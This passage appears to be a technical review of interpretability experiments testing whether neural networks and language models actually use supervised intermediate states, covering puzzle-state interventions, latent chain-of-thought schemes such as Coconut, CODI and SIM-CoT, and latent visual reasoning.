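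This arrangement makes it difficult to decide whether the 7 in the example list should become j. It should when the comparison between 2 and 3 ends the inner loop, but that comparison takes place at the other end of the chain. Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a virtual node that collects information from every link in the chain and sends a summary to every item. They also attached a small readout to the virtual node and trained it to indicate whether the inner loop was continuing or ending. They did not need this readout after training.

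After training only on lists of 16 items, the network sorted every test list correctly at lengths 16, 64 and 128, and every intermediate state was correct too. When trained without the extra readout loss on the virtual node, it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16.

The network failed even though the virtual node still had access to all the information it needed. The losses on the items' states also indirectly rewarded the network for detecting when the loop ended, since the 7 cannot change state at the right time otherwise. But the network did not learn to detect this until a loss trained the signal directly. The score for the failed version counts only fully sorted lists, so it doesn't show how close the network came. A single missed ending could be enough to make the rest of a run wrong.

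Both the architecture and the supervision were therefore necessary. The discrete states limited what could pass from one step to the next, so the network could not carry a hidden early answer through the run. The hints and the extra readout loss taught it what to put in those states and in the virtual node. The ordinary network could lower its output loss without learning the hints, because other information could reach the answer.

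In the discrete sorter, the next step uses the same few bits that are read out as an item's state, so the architecture guarantees that the network relies on them. The virtual node is less transparent because it still uses an ordinary vector, though the network recomputes that vector at each step. It also spreads its attention over all the links in the list, which could become a problem on very long lists. The perfect scores up to length 128 are strong evidence that the network learned insertion sort, but they fall short of the guarantee for every length that the graph networks have.

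This reliability depends on knowing the algorithm in advance. Mylonas and Spyropoulos had to supply the chain, the comparisons, the six states, the correct state at every step and the signal for the end of the loop. A developer can do this for insertion sort, and perhaps for a language model that has to track a simple running state, but nobody has a complete list of states for open-ended reasoning.

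## Language models trained to write down a running state

A developer can label a simple running state at every step, and a language model can write it out as text after each move. In 2026, researchers trained models to do this on a small puzzle. They then changed the internal value of a written state without changing the text, and the models usually applied the next move to the changed value. This is unusually direct evidence that a network uses a state it learned to report, but the result depends heavily on the model reading back what it writes.

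### A puzzle in which order matters

The puzzle has eight states, each combining one of four cells in a two-by-two grid with one extra bit, called the order bit. Every move leads to a neighbouring cell, and the final cell depends only on the start and on which moves occur. The order bit also depends on the order of the moves, so a model that only counts them can get it wrong.

The puzzle has two versions, each based on a group of order eight, meaning eight elements with a rule for combining any two of them. One version uses the quaternions 1, i, j and k and their negatives, for which i × j = k but j × i = −k. The symbol corresponds to the cell and the sign to the order bit. The other version uses the eight symmetries of a square. Both versions have the same cells and moves but update the order bit differently. For example, making the move called T twice from the starting state leads back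 to that state in the square version, but in the quaternion version it leads back to the same cell with the order bit flipped.

The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 3,782 sequences of one to six moves for each version, with three wordings of each problem. The model had to write the cell and the order bit after every move, each as a single letter, before giving the final state. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same moves and final states without the states in between. A third model had no training on the puzzle.

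The readout here is the model's own output layer. The loss on each letter trains a hidden state to decode into that letter, which then becomes part of the model's input. The researchers edited the later hidden state that receives the letter, rather than the one that produces it.

### Changing the value behind the letter

Suppose the correct trace (the list of states so far) ends with cell 11 and order bit 1. The researchers replaced part of the hidden state (16 of 3,584 directions) at the letter for the order bit, in layer 12 of 28, with the value for cell 11 and order bit 0. They left the letter itself unchanged, so the text still gave the order bit as 1. They then let the model continue and checked whether its next order bit matched the result of applying the next move to the edited state.

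The result matched the edited state's prediction in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the square version. Editing random directions instead, or everything except the chosen 16, reduced the figure to about 2%. In both versions, flipping the order bit before a move always flips it afterwards, so the edited and original states predict opposite results. A model that ignores the edit and makes no other mistakes therefore scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 50%.

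This is an interchange intervention with a prediction for each case. The starting state and all the moves were still in the prompt, so the model could in principle have recomputed the original state and ignored the edit, but on most problems it didn't.

An edit could also produce the predicted bit without acting as a state, by pushing the model towards one letter whatever move came next. To check this, the researchers used only cases where two moves lead to different bits, and compared how often the model's output fitted the move it was given with how often it fitted the other move. The rates differed by 0.57 in the quaternion version and 0.68 in the square version, where zero would mean no preference.

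The edit might also carry over an answer from another problem. As a second control, the researchers took the replacement value from a trace whose next state differed from the one the current move should produce. If the edit had carried over an answer, the model should have repeated the other trace's next bit. Instead, it followed the current move in 80% of quaternion cases and 90% of square cases.

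The result also holds in a second model. Mistral-7B, trained the same way, followed the edited state in 93% of quaternion cases and 94% of square cases, and it passed both controls by wider margins than Qwen did.

The researchers also investigated how the edited value reaches the next state. In the quaternion version, most of the edit's effect passes through a single attention connection in layer 22, from the letter for the order bit to the position where the model predicts the next one. Blocking that connection removed 94% of the effect and left the model's ordinary predictions intact. In the square version, blocking any single connection removed at most about a quarter of the effect, and blocking a set of four removed 69% on average. The model therefore reads the written state back through identifiable connections, although the researchers mapped only part of the route in the square version.

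### Changing an answer is an easier test

The same researchers compared their edit with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a hidden state to change what a model does. They steered Qwen2.5-7B towards putting verbs in the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B towards translating English into Spanish, after showing each model examples with scrambled answers. As a reference, they copied hidden states from a run with correct examples into every later layer. Steering achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

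But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the scrambled and correct runs at that layer. When scaled down to that size, they produced less than 2% of the reference effect. Copying in the correct run's hidden state at that one layer did no better. So steering can change an answer without recreating the state the model would normally have at that point. The puzzle edit is better evidence that the model uses a state, because the edit's effect depends on the next move in the way the puzzle's rules require.

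### Where readability rose and where use rose

A linear probe could read the order bit perfectly at the edited letter in all three models. The letter is part of the text, so this result is not evidence about the effect of training. The researchers therefore also probed for the *next* order bit, which a model has to compute. The table gives the best probe accuracy at any layer, along with the results of the edit.

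| Training | Next bit readable, quaternion | Follows edit, quaternion | Next bit readable, square | Follows edit, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on the puzzle | 53.5% | Chance | 74.8% | Chance |
| Final states only | 51.5% | Chance | 75.7% | Chance |
| Every state | 96.5% | 80% | 96.3% | 91% |

Training on every state made the network use the state more at a place where it was already perfectly readable. It also made the result of the next move more readable, mostly in the last layers. Training only on final states did not increase either the use of the state or the readability of the next result by much, so practice on the puzzle does not explain the difference.

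In the square version, the next bit was partly readable even in the model that had never seen the puzzle. This may not mean much. If T and its inverse never change the order bit there, as the researchers' diagram of the group suggests, and the other two moves change it half the time, then a probe that repeats the current bit is right 75% of the time.

The comparison is also limited because the two weaker models had never learned to continue a list of states. A model that can't predict the next state will fail the edit test whether or not it uses the current one, so their chance-level scores aren't evidence that they bypassed the written state. The comparison does show that training on the intermediate states taught the model to update a written state. It can't show whether making the state more readable led the model to use it more, because the same training produced both changes.

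### When the model writes its own trace

In the main test, the researchers supplied the correct trace up to the edited letter. In a follow-up, Qwen wrote the trace itself, and the researchers kept only runs in which every letter up to that point was correct. These made up 46% of runs in the quaternion version and 77% in the square version.

| Measure | Quaternion | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows the edited state | 66% | 90% |
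| Preference for the current move over the other trace's continuation (gap) | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Final answer follows the edited state | 72% | 85% |

The researchers had set 70% as the threshold for success on the first measure, so the quaternion version failed. The square version passed, but its gap on the conflicting-continuation control fell from 0.81 to 0.39, so the model followed the current move only about 69% of the time when the two disagreed. The estimate of the gap is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.59.

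It isn't obvious why the results were weaker. In the runs that passed the filter, the text up to the edit was the same as in a supplied trace. The difference must therefore come from which problems passed the filter or from what the model wrote after the edit, such as the letter for the next cell, which comes before the next order bit. The filter also leaves out every run with an earlier mistake, and those are the runs a person checking the trace would most want to know about. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model relies on a written state that is wrong.

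### Why this does not carry over to a discarded readout

A model that writes its states learns from a loss of the form

sum over steps of −log p(next state | question, states so far)

During training, the input includes the earlier states in the trace. The loss on each state therefore rewards the model for computing it from the previous state, if that is the easiest way to get it right. In the puzzle it clearly is, because a table of 32 entries (eight states times four moves) gives every next state, while a model that ignores the trace has to combine up to six moves at once.

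If a developer trains a probe on a hidden state and then discards the probe's output, the loss doesn't reward the network for using that state, and the network can ignore it just as in the three-bit example. The success of the puzzle edit is therefore evidence about a state on a path that the model could easily use and that training had rewarded it for using.

The advantage of reading back a written state grows with the length of the problem. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on similar puzzles with 60 states. Of the transformer designs compared, only the one that wrote down every state learned to handle long sequences. To test whether it used what it had written, Zhang and colleagues divided the possible moves into subsets, trained it on sequences that each drew on a single subset, and tested it on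 sequences that mixed moves from different subsets. It made no errors, although a shortcut based on the moves alone should have failed on combinations absent from training. Zhang and colleagues accept that this doesn't rule out every other shortcut.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether a model relies on its written steps by changing them. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to multiply numbers step by step, then altered one intermediate value during a run. When they changed a carried 2 to a 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as it should if it uses the carried digit. But when it multiplied 7967 by 1000, it copied 7967 regardless of the carried digit. Such shortcuts, usually on multiplications by 0 or 1, were the most common reason edits failed. The same model can therefore rely on its written steps in hard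 parts of a problem and ignore them in easy parts.

The value doesn't have to be text to be useful in this way. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained an extra output layer to decode each intermediate number into a single vector, which the model then received as its next input. Accuracy on multiplication was almost the same as with written digits. This readout differs from a discarded one because its output goes back into the model.

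Even so, when a model's answer is computed through the written steps, the content of those steps may not matter. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes. Some models learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the route. Others trained on the same mazes, but with each maze paired with the A* steps for a different maze.

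| Training | Correct routes, mazes without loops | Correct routes, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct search steps | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Another maze's search steps | 83.3% | 89.1% |

(The routes-only model trained on mazes without loops, so its result in the last column is for an unfamiliar kind of maze. Each of the others trained on the kind on which the table tests it.)

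The models in the last row never wrote a valid search, so they cannot have found their routes by following one. Writing something down helped them a great deal, even when it was about the wrong maze. Valmeekam and colleagues did not alter the search steps during a run, so this does not prove that the models in the middle row ignored theirs. As with shuffled concept labels, the result shows what a training method allows, not how a particular model works.

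Further training can also weaken the connection between steps and answers. After reinforcement learning, the model with correct search steps found routes through 89.1% of the cave-like mazes, up from 56.2%, but the share of valid searches fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026), a small audit of eleven language models, likewise reports little reliance on the written reasoning in several of them. The audit may have missed some reliance, because a model could have copied what it needed to other positions before the edited layer.

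### Readable states without a readout loss

A developer can also make hidden states easier to read without training any readout. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a transformer to produce hidden states from which a small second network can predict what comes next. If h_t is the last layer's hidden state at position t and x_{t+1} is the next token, the second network p predicts the next hidden state from both:

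total loss = next-token loss + λ₁ × distance(p(h_t, x_{t+1}), h_{t+1}) + λ₂ × token mismatch

The token mismatch measures how much the predicted and real states differ in the next token they imply. Training uses no labels for concepts or reasoning steps. After training, the transformer can run without the second network.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model predicts both tokens and hidden states perfectly, h_t must be a *belief state*, meaning that it contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. This is because h_t is enough to predict the next token, then the next hidden state, then the token after that, and so on to the end. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can look up earlier tokens and so can predict well without storing a summary of them.

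They trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Compared with ordinary training, the new objective raised the share of valid routes between unfamiliar pairs of places from 97.0% to 98.7%, and from 85% to 95% when the experimenters forced random detours. The hidden states also varied along about 53 effective dimensions instead of 160. These results measure behaviour and compression, so they don't show which part of a hidden state the model uses.

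An experiment published in August 2026 tested whether this kind of training makes a particular quantity easier to read. Small transformers moved around a grid where they could observe only nearby walls and their own moves, so they had to work out their position from the history. The researcher froze each model and trained a linear probe to find its position. The probe's accuracy was about 0.71 after ordinary training and about 0.95 after training to predict ahead. A more powerful probe could not recover the position from the ordinary model either, which suggests that the information was missing, not just stored in a form the linear probe couldn't read. The gap widened in models four times as large.

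Two methods that train a model to predict several future tokens did about equally well, so the improvement is not specific to predicting hidden states. The more compact states that Teoh and colleagues' method produces did not make monitoring more efficient or more reliable.

In one respect a successful probe means more here than it does on a supervised state, since nobody trained the models to make position readable. But the researcher only read positions and never edited one, so the result shows only that position can be decoded. The belief-state theorem doesn't show that the model uses it either, because the theorem applies to the last layer. In an ordinary transformer, that layer's output is used only to predict the next token, while later token positions read from the layers below. The output can therefore hold a complete summary of the past even if the model never uses most of it.

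These models probably use position, because it helps predict which walls come next. To test this, a researcher could adapt the puzzle experiment by replacing the part of the hidden state that encodes one cell with the value for another, then checking whether the model predicts the walls around the second cell.

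## Hidden reasoning steps trained to decode into text

A language model that writes out its reasoning steps receives them back as input, so it can easily use them. In latent reasoning, the model instead feeds its hidden states back in, and a developer can train those states to decode into the written steps they replace. The model can then use the supervised states, but it also has access to the question throughout and can sometimes answer from that alone.

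### Feeding hidden states back in

After reading the question x, the model adds the last layer's hidden state at the final position to its input, as if it were another word, and repeats this for K steps. The state at latent step k is

z_k = H(x, z_1, …, z_{k−1})

where H is the whole network. The model then writes an answer y with probability p(y | x, z_1, …, z_K).

Each state can depend on the ones before it, so a loss on the second step can train the model to use the first step when computing the second. But like other readout losses, this loss doesn't reward the model for using either step to produce the answer.

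### Four training schemes

Cui and colleagues compared four schemes that all learn from problems with worked solutions but use those solutions differently.

| Scheme | How training uses the worked solution | Loss on each latent step |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Replaces written steps with latent ones over successive stages | None |
| CODI | Trains the same model to write the solution, then matches the latent run to the written run just before the answer | None |
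| SIM-CoT | Adds a decoder to Coconut or CODI that must write step k from latent state k | The decoder's errors |
| CoLaR | Averages the vectors of every few consecutive tokens and uses the averages as targets | Mismatch with the target |

Coconut first trains the model on the full written solution to the pencil problem. It then replaces "3 × 12 = 36" with a latent step and trains the model to write "36 − 5 = 31" after it. This rewards a latent state that helps the model write the second step, but no loss requires that state to decode to anything. In the last stage, the second step becomes latent too, and the loss applies only to the answer.

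Cui and colleagues call Coconut and CODI weakly supervised, and SIM-CoT and CoLaR strongly supervised. But SIM-CoT's decoder constrains a hidden state less than CoLaR's target vector does. CoLaR's target works much like the image features that latent steps are trained to match in some other models.

### SIM-CoT's decoder

In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to fix an instability in Coconut. When they increased the number of latent steps to five, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. The latent states had become nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, almost never to operators such as + and −.

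Their remedy is a second language model, the decoder, with the same architecture as the first. It receives z_k and must write step k of the solution, without seeing the question:

step loss = −(sum over steps k and tokens t) log p(y_{k,t} | z_k, y_{k,1}, …, y_{k,t−1})

Here y_{k,t} is the t-th token of step k. The full objective is

total loss = λ_step × step loss + λ_ans × answer loss

where the answer loss is −log p(y | x, z_1, …, z_K). After training, the developer discards the decoder, so it doesn't slow the model down, but anyone who keeps a copy can use it to read the latent steps.

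The decoder can't see the question, but the answer stage can. Some other designs also train the states through a reader that can't see the question. A low step loss is also weaker evidence about the state than it seems, because during training the decoder sees the earlier tokens of the step it is writing. Once it has "3 × 12 =", it may be able to work out 36 itself, so the state would need to hold only the two factors. The last step usually contains the final answer, so the model could copy its answer from the last state even if it hadn't used the earlier ones.

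The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | Scheme | Without the decoder loss | With it | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
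| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

The gains are large for Coconut and modest for CODI, which was already more accurate. With the decoder loss, Coconut remained stable at 8 or 16 latent tokens. Wei and colleagues show that the decoder can turn latent states into sensible steps, but their main experiments don't test whether the answer depends on those states.

### Removing or corrupting the latent steps

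Cui and colleagues looked for shortcuts on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a logic task with invented categories. A ProsQA question lists rules such as "every zumpus is a jompus" and asks which of two categories a character belongs to, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

They first had each model answer with no latent steps. On ProsQA, this barely changed the accuracy of Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT, but CoLaR's fell to about 50%. On GSM8K, CoLaR fell almost to zero, while CODI on Llama 3.2 1B still got around 30% of problems right, close to the 28.8% Wei and colleagues measured for a model trained to answer directly. CODI's normal accuracy was about 56%, so its latent steps added roughly 25 points.

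In the second test, the model finished its latent steps, Cui and colleagues added random noise to the latent embedding, and the model then answered. The noise was typically over 100 times as large as the embedding. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Scheme | GSM8K, no noise | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, no noise | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
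| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

Cui and colleagues contrast the latent schemes with written reasoning, whose score on ProsQA fell to 0.4% when they added noise to its last token. A model that had lost all information about the question could still score about 50% by naming one of the two categories, so the noise must have stopped the model from giving a usable answer. Since a low score in this test can come from disruption rather than lost information, the results that survived the noise are more informative.

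On ProsQA, Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT can almost certainly answer without intact latent steps. The step decoder changed this very little, even though it puts a loss on every latent step.

The decoder mattered more on GSM8K. In these tests SIM-CoT is CODI plus the decoder loss, so comparing the two isolates the decoder's effect. On Llama they were about equally accurate without noise, but under noise CODI kept 27.5% and SIM-CoT only 10.1%. On GPT-2, CODI kept 8.9% and SIM-CoT 7.1%, a small difference, and the weakly supervised Coconut kept only 3.8%. So the finding that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts holds for the step decoder on one model and one task, and is doubtful elsewhere.

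CoLaR relied on its latent steps on both tasks and in both models. It was also the least accurate scheme on GSM8K, and on Llama it did worse than models trained to answer directly. CoLaR may rely on its latent steps because its targets are averages of the vectors the model receives when it reads text. The model may therefore already be able to compute an answer from such vectors, but these tests don't check that.

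Cui and colleagues report that strong supervision reduces the number of possibilities a model keeps open, but this effect also varies between the schemes. They sampled 100 answers to each GSM8K problem and counted the different ones. On GPT-2, the average was 13.0 for CODI, 13.6 for SIM-CoT and 3.2 for CoLaR. On Llama, it was 6.4, 7.5 and 7.6. SIM-CoT's step decoder didn't reduce variety in either model, so the effect may be specific to compression targets like CoLaR's, and CoLaR showed it only on GPT-2.

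### Decoding steps from Coconut and CODI

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested Coconut and CODI, each trained to use six latent steps, by ending those steps early and checking whether the answer changed. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, a similar logic task, the models rarely needed any latent steps to reach the answer they gave with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps.

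On GSM8K, every model needed at least some of its latent steps, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable reasoning there. They passed each latent state through the model's own output layer and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. They then worked backwards from the answer, searching these tokens for each intermediate result and, at earlier positions, the numbers that produced it. They ignored operators, which rarely appeared.

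When the search could take numbers from the question as well as from the latent states, it found a complete known solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. When every number had to appear in a latent state, the rate was 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 but 8% to 17% for the other three models. Those three apparently store intermediate results rather than whole steps, which is reasonable because the other numbers are still in the question.

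The search rarely found solutions by chance. When the targets were the solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length, it found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time. When the model's answer was wrong, the search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time.

Neither Coconut nor CODI has a loss that trains each latent state to decode into a step. The result is therefore closer to a successful probe of a frozen network than to a successful probe of a supervised state, though Dilgren and Wiegreffe still call the evidence correlational.

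They also developed a method that doesn't need a known solution. They guess which calculation each latent state holds, change one of the numbers in the question, and check whether the decoded result changes to match. For correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, they found a chain of steps that passed all three such checks in 67% of cases, and one that passed at least one check per step in 93%. The rate was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers. This shows that the decoded values change with the question as expected, but changing the question affects every route to the answer, so the test can't show that the answer depends on those values. The readout might still be useful, because failing to find a chain is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

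### Patching individual steps

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a small CODI model on arithmetic with known intermediate values. The model starts with one number, then repeatedly multiplies by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the answer is 16.

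A probe could read the intermediate value at all six latent steps. To find out where the model used it, Liang and Pan changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and then restored one hidden state at a time from the correct run. Restoring the state at the marker that opens the latent steps recovered up to 100% of the answers. Restoring the first latent step recovered around 80%, and restoring the second recovered around 70%. Restoring any later step recovered none, even though the probe could read the value there.

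The model may still have used some of the later steps despite that null result. In another test, Liang and Pan blocked the answer from drawing on every latent position except one, and any one of the first four steps was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The model apparently holds several copies of the value, so correcting a late copy leaves wrong copies elsewhere. The fifth and sixth steps were the only readable ones that showed no sign of use in either test.

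With four or more multiplications, the latent steps didn't form a longer chain, and only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number such as 41 instead of 50, accuracy dropped and the readable trace disappeared. They attribute this to how much of the earlier calculation the model has to remember. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so much of the earlier calculation stops mattering, whereas with a prime no step discards information.

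In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent state at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI. In several models, this changed about 10% to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8K, and the middle steps often mattered most. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10% of answers. These figures probably understate how much the models rely on their latent states, as single-step deletions did in the Sudoku network.

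Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affected the answer they could decode at each later step. In written reasoning, a step usually had the strongest influence on the one right after it, but in latent reasoning the strongest influence often skipped steps. Every step in a decoded list could therefore be correct while the list still misleads readers about how one step led to another.

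None of these edits replaces all the latent states with those of a different problem. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this swap on latent states that, as in Coconut, had no loss of their own. It changed only 2.5% of answers, while the same swap with written reasoning changed 95%. Deleting all the latent states changed 10.7%, more than swapping them did, which suggests that the model's answers depended more on having typical vectors in those positions than on what the vectors contained.

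Chang and colleagues interpret the swap as transferring a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of swaps moved the output towards the other problem's answer. But the average effect was tiny, and if this percentage counts every shift in that direction, however small, chance alone would produce about 50%. They also changed 24.1% of answers by nudging an early state in whatever direction made the correct answer more likely. That shows the state can influence the answer, but because the nudge was chosen for its effect on the answer, it provides little evidence about what the model normally does.

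### Why answer-only training fails

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, models did not learn useful latent steps from the answer alone. On GSM8K, GPT-2 scored 18.3% with latent steps and 18.7% without them, compared with 43.1% with written reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern, scoring 33.8%, 33.0% and 60.2% respectively.

They attribute the failure to the weak training signal at the later latent steps, which left the model relying mainly on the early ones. The hidden states also drifted away from the region occupied by embeddings of written reasoning.

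Coconut-style staged training avoids the first problem because each new latent step comes just before a written step that has its own loss. This raised accuracy to 31.2%. Part of the gain depended on resetting the optimiser at the start of each stage, which clears its running average of past gradients. Without the reset, accuracy was 24.7%.

Chen and colleagues then added either a step decoder like SIM-CoT's or a target equal to the average embedding of the step's words. To measure how much reasoning the states held, they froze the trained models and trained a new probe to write each step from its latent state. A lower probe loss means the probe recovered more of the step. The losses below come from a small transformer probe, but two other kinds of probe gave the same ranking of the models.

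| Training | Accuracy | Probe loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged, with step decoder | 34.9% | 0.375 |
| Staged | 31.2% | 0.722 |
| Answer only, with step decoder | 18.2% | 0.775 |
| Answer only | 18.3% | 0.824 |
| Answer only, with average target | 13.1% | 1.049 |
| Staged, with average target | 23.2% | 1.097 |

(With two latent states per step, the model in the first row reached 39.1%.)

Without staged training, adding the step decoder did not improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues say the model stored each step for the decoder but computed its answer another way. The probe gives only weak support for this, because the hidden states trained with the decoder were hardly more readable than those trained without it. The decoder loss may instead have failed to make the hidden states encode the steps.

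They blame the average target's poor results partly on the target, since averaging loses the order of the words. But a model given the correct averages as input scored 41.2%, while the model trained to produce them scored 23.2%. The averages evidently hold most of the information needed to answer, and learning to produce them is the harder part.

### Does recoverable reasoning explain accuracy?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning a probe can recover limits accuracy, but their table contains a clear exception. The staged model with the average target has the highest probe loss of the six models, yet it is more accurate than every answer-only model. Across the six, the rank correlation between accuracy and low probe loss is 0.6, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in eight.

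Even a perfect correlation between readable steps and accurate answers across models wouldn't show that any one model uses what the probe recovers. A training method could improve both through separate effects on the same weights.

Results on PrOntoQA suggest that accuracy and probe loss could both improve in a model that barely needs its latent steps. Chen and colleagues found that staged training raised GPT-2's accuracy there from 78.6% to 97.4% and lowered its probe loss from 0.546 to 0.434, which fits their theory. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut, which uses the same kind of staged training, can almost always reach the same answers on PrOntoQA without any latent steps. The two teams trained separate models, so the results don't prove that this happened in either one.

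CoLaR may be an example of the reverse, a model that relies on latent steps that are hard to read. Its targets resemble the average target, which produced the least readable states in Chen and colleagues' tests. Yet it relied on its latent steps more consistently than any other scheme Cui and colleagues studied.

### Better states or better weights

A loss on each step might raise accuracy in two ways. The model may compute its answer from the supervised states, which now hold better information. Or the extra loss may improve how the model reads the question and writes the answer, because the same weights do both and also produce the latent states. In the second case, accuracy could rise even if the answer did not depend on the states.

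The best evidence for an effect on shared weights comes from models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer directly, after latent steps and after written steps. Within each model, all three modes shared the same weights and training data. On both logic tasks, direct answers scored within 0.4 points of answers given after latent steps. On GSM8K, latent steps improved one CODI model's score by 5.9 points over direct answers, but in the other three models their effect ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.4. The models thus got most of the benefit of training on worked solutions without using latent steps. However, learning three ways to answer may have made the latent mode worse than it would be in a model trained only for latent reasoning.

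Liang and Pan found that shared weights also affect what the latent states contain. On chains of 31 multiplications, the late intermediate values remained readable after they removed the CODI loss that matches the latent run to the written one. The values disappeared only when Liang and Pan also removed the loss that trains the model to write out solutions. That loss never applies directly to a latent state, so its effect must come through the shared weights. The two explanations can both be true of the same model.

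Some evidence suggests that the step decoder's gains come through the hidden states. If the decoder only improved the weights, SIM-CoT should have kept at least as much accuracy as CODI under noise, but on Llama it kept much less. However, the two were almost equally accurate without noise in those tests, so there was hardly any gain to explain. The biggest gains came from adding the decoder to Coconut, and Cui and colleagues report no results for that combination.

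To separate the explanations, a developer could run a control that adds the step decoder during training at extra positions that the later latent steps and the answer cannot attend to. The step loss would still train the shared weights, but the states it supervised could not help with the answer. If Coconut on GPT-2 still rose from 36.6% to about 44.8%, better weights would explain the gain. If it stayed near 36.6%, the gain would depend on access to the supervised states.

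An easier test for trained models is to swap in latent states from another problem and compare Coconut trained with and without the decoder loss. If the model trained with the decoder keeps its lead, that lead can't depend on the content of the states. If it loses the lead, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that relies on its latent steps will also follow the wrong ones, even if its weights have improved.

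An experimenter could test whether the model uses a decoded step in its calculation by running an interchange intervention on the first latent step of the pencil problem and letting the model recompute the next one. Editing the last state could show only that the model copies its answer from that state. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Liang and Pan, and Li and colleagues all studied Coconut or CODI, so their results don't show how SIM-CoT's supervised states would respond. Even if SIM-CoT gave the predicted answers, its higher accuracy could come partly from better weights, so the control during training would also be necessary.

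## Hidden reasoning steps trained to match image features

In latent visual reasoning, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) goes through several hidden steps before it answers a question about an image. Developers train these steps to match features of the relevant part of the image rather than written reasoning steps. In most systems researchers have tested, the answer barely depends on the hidden steps. Models rely on them more when training prevents the model from using the image directly as it produces the answer.

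### A second look at part of the image

Suppose a model is asked the colour of a small flag in a photograph of a crowded street. A vision encoder turns the photograph into a long series of vectors, which the language model receives with the question. A person would probably look at the flag again before answering. The model instead runs several latent steps before it answers, which are meant to imitate this second look.

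The training data include a box around the flag. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems use it. In the simplest version, the vision encoder's features for the boxed region become target vectors, and the loss includes a term for the distance between each hidden state and its target. This is either the squared distance or one based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. To read one of these hidden states, a person would look for the image region whose features are closest to it.

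During training, most of these systems feed in the true target as the next input, whatever the model predicted. They feed the model's own predictions back in only at test time. During training, the predicted vector therefore affects only the distance term, and the answer loss never trains the model to produce a vector that it can use later.

### Five variants of one loss

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, tested whether a closer match to image features goes with better answers. They trained five variants of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, for 2,500 steps each on the same 438,000 questions about images with bounding boxes. The basic loss was the answer loss plus 0.1 times the mean squared distance to the target features.

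The baseline used that loss unchanged. The "noisy" variant added random noise to the target features that the model received as input, and the "dropped" variant removed the distance term after 1,500 steps. The other two variants split the latent steps into stages, first matching a wider box around the region and then the region itself. The three-stage variant added an unsupervised stage between these two.

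The accuracy figures below are for V*, and the last two columns give the change in percentage points after an edit to the latent steps.

| Variant | Cosine similarity to target | Accuracy | Steps set to zero | Steps from another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Noisy | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Dropped | 0.464 | 69.6% | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Two-stage | 0.777 | 57.1% | 0.0 | +2.1 |
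| Three-stage | 0.769 | 57.1% | +2.1 | +2.6 |

Across the five models, the correlation between cosine similarity and accuracy was −0.94. The models with the closest match were the least accurate, and they also did worse on two other benchmarks.

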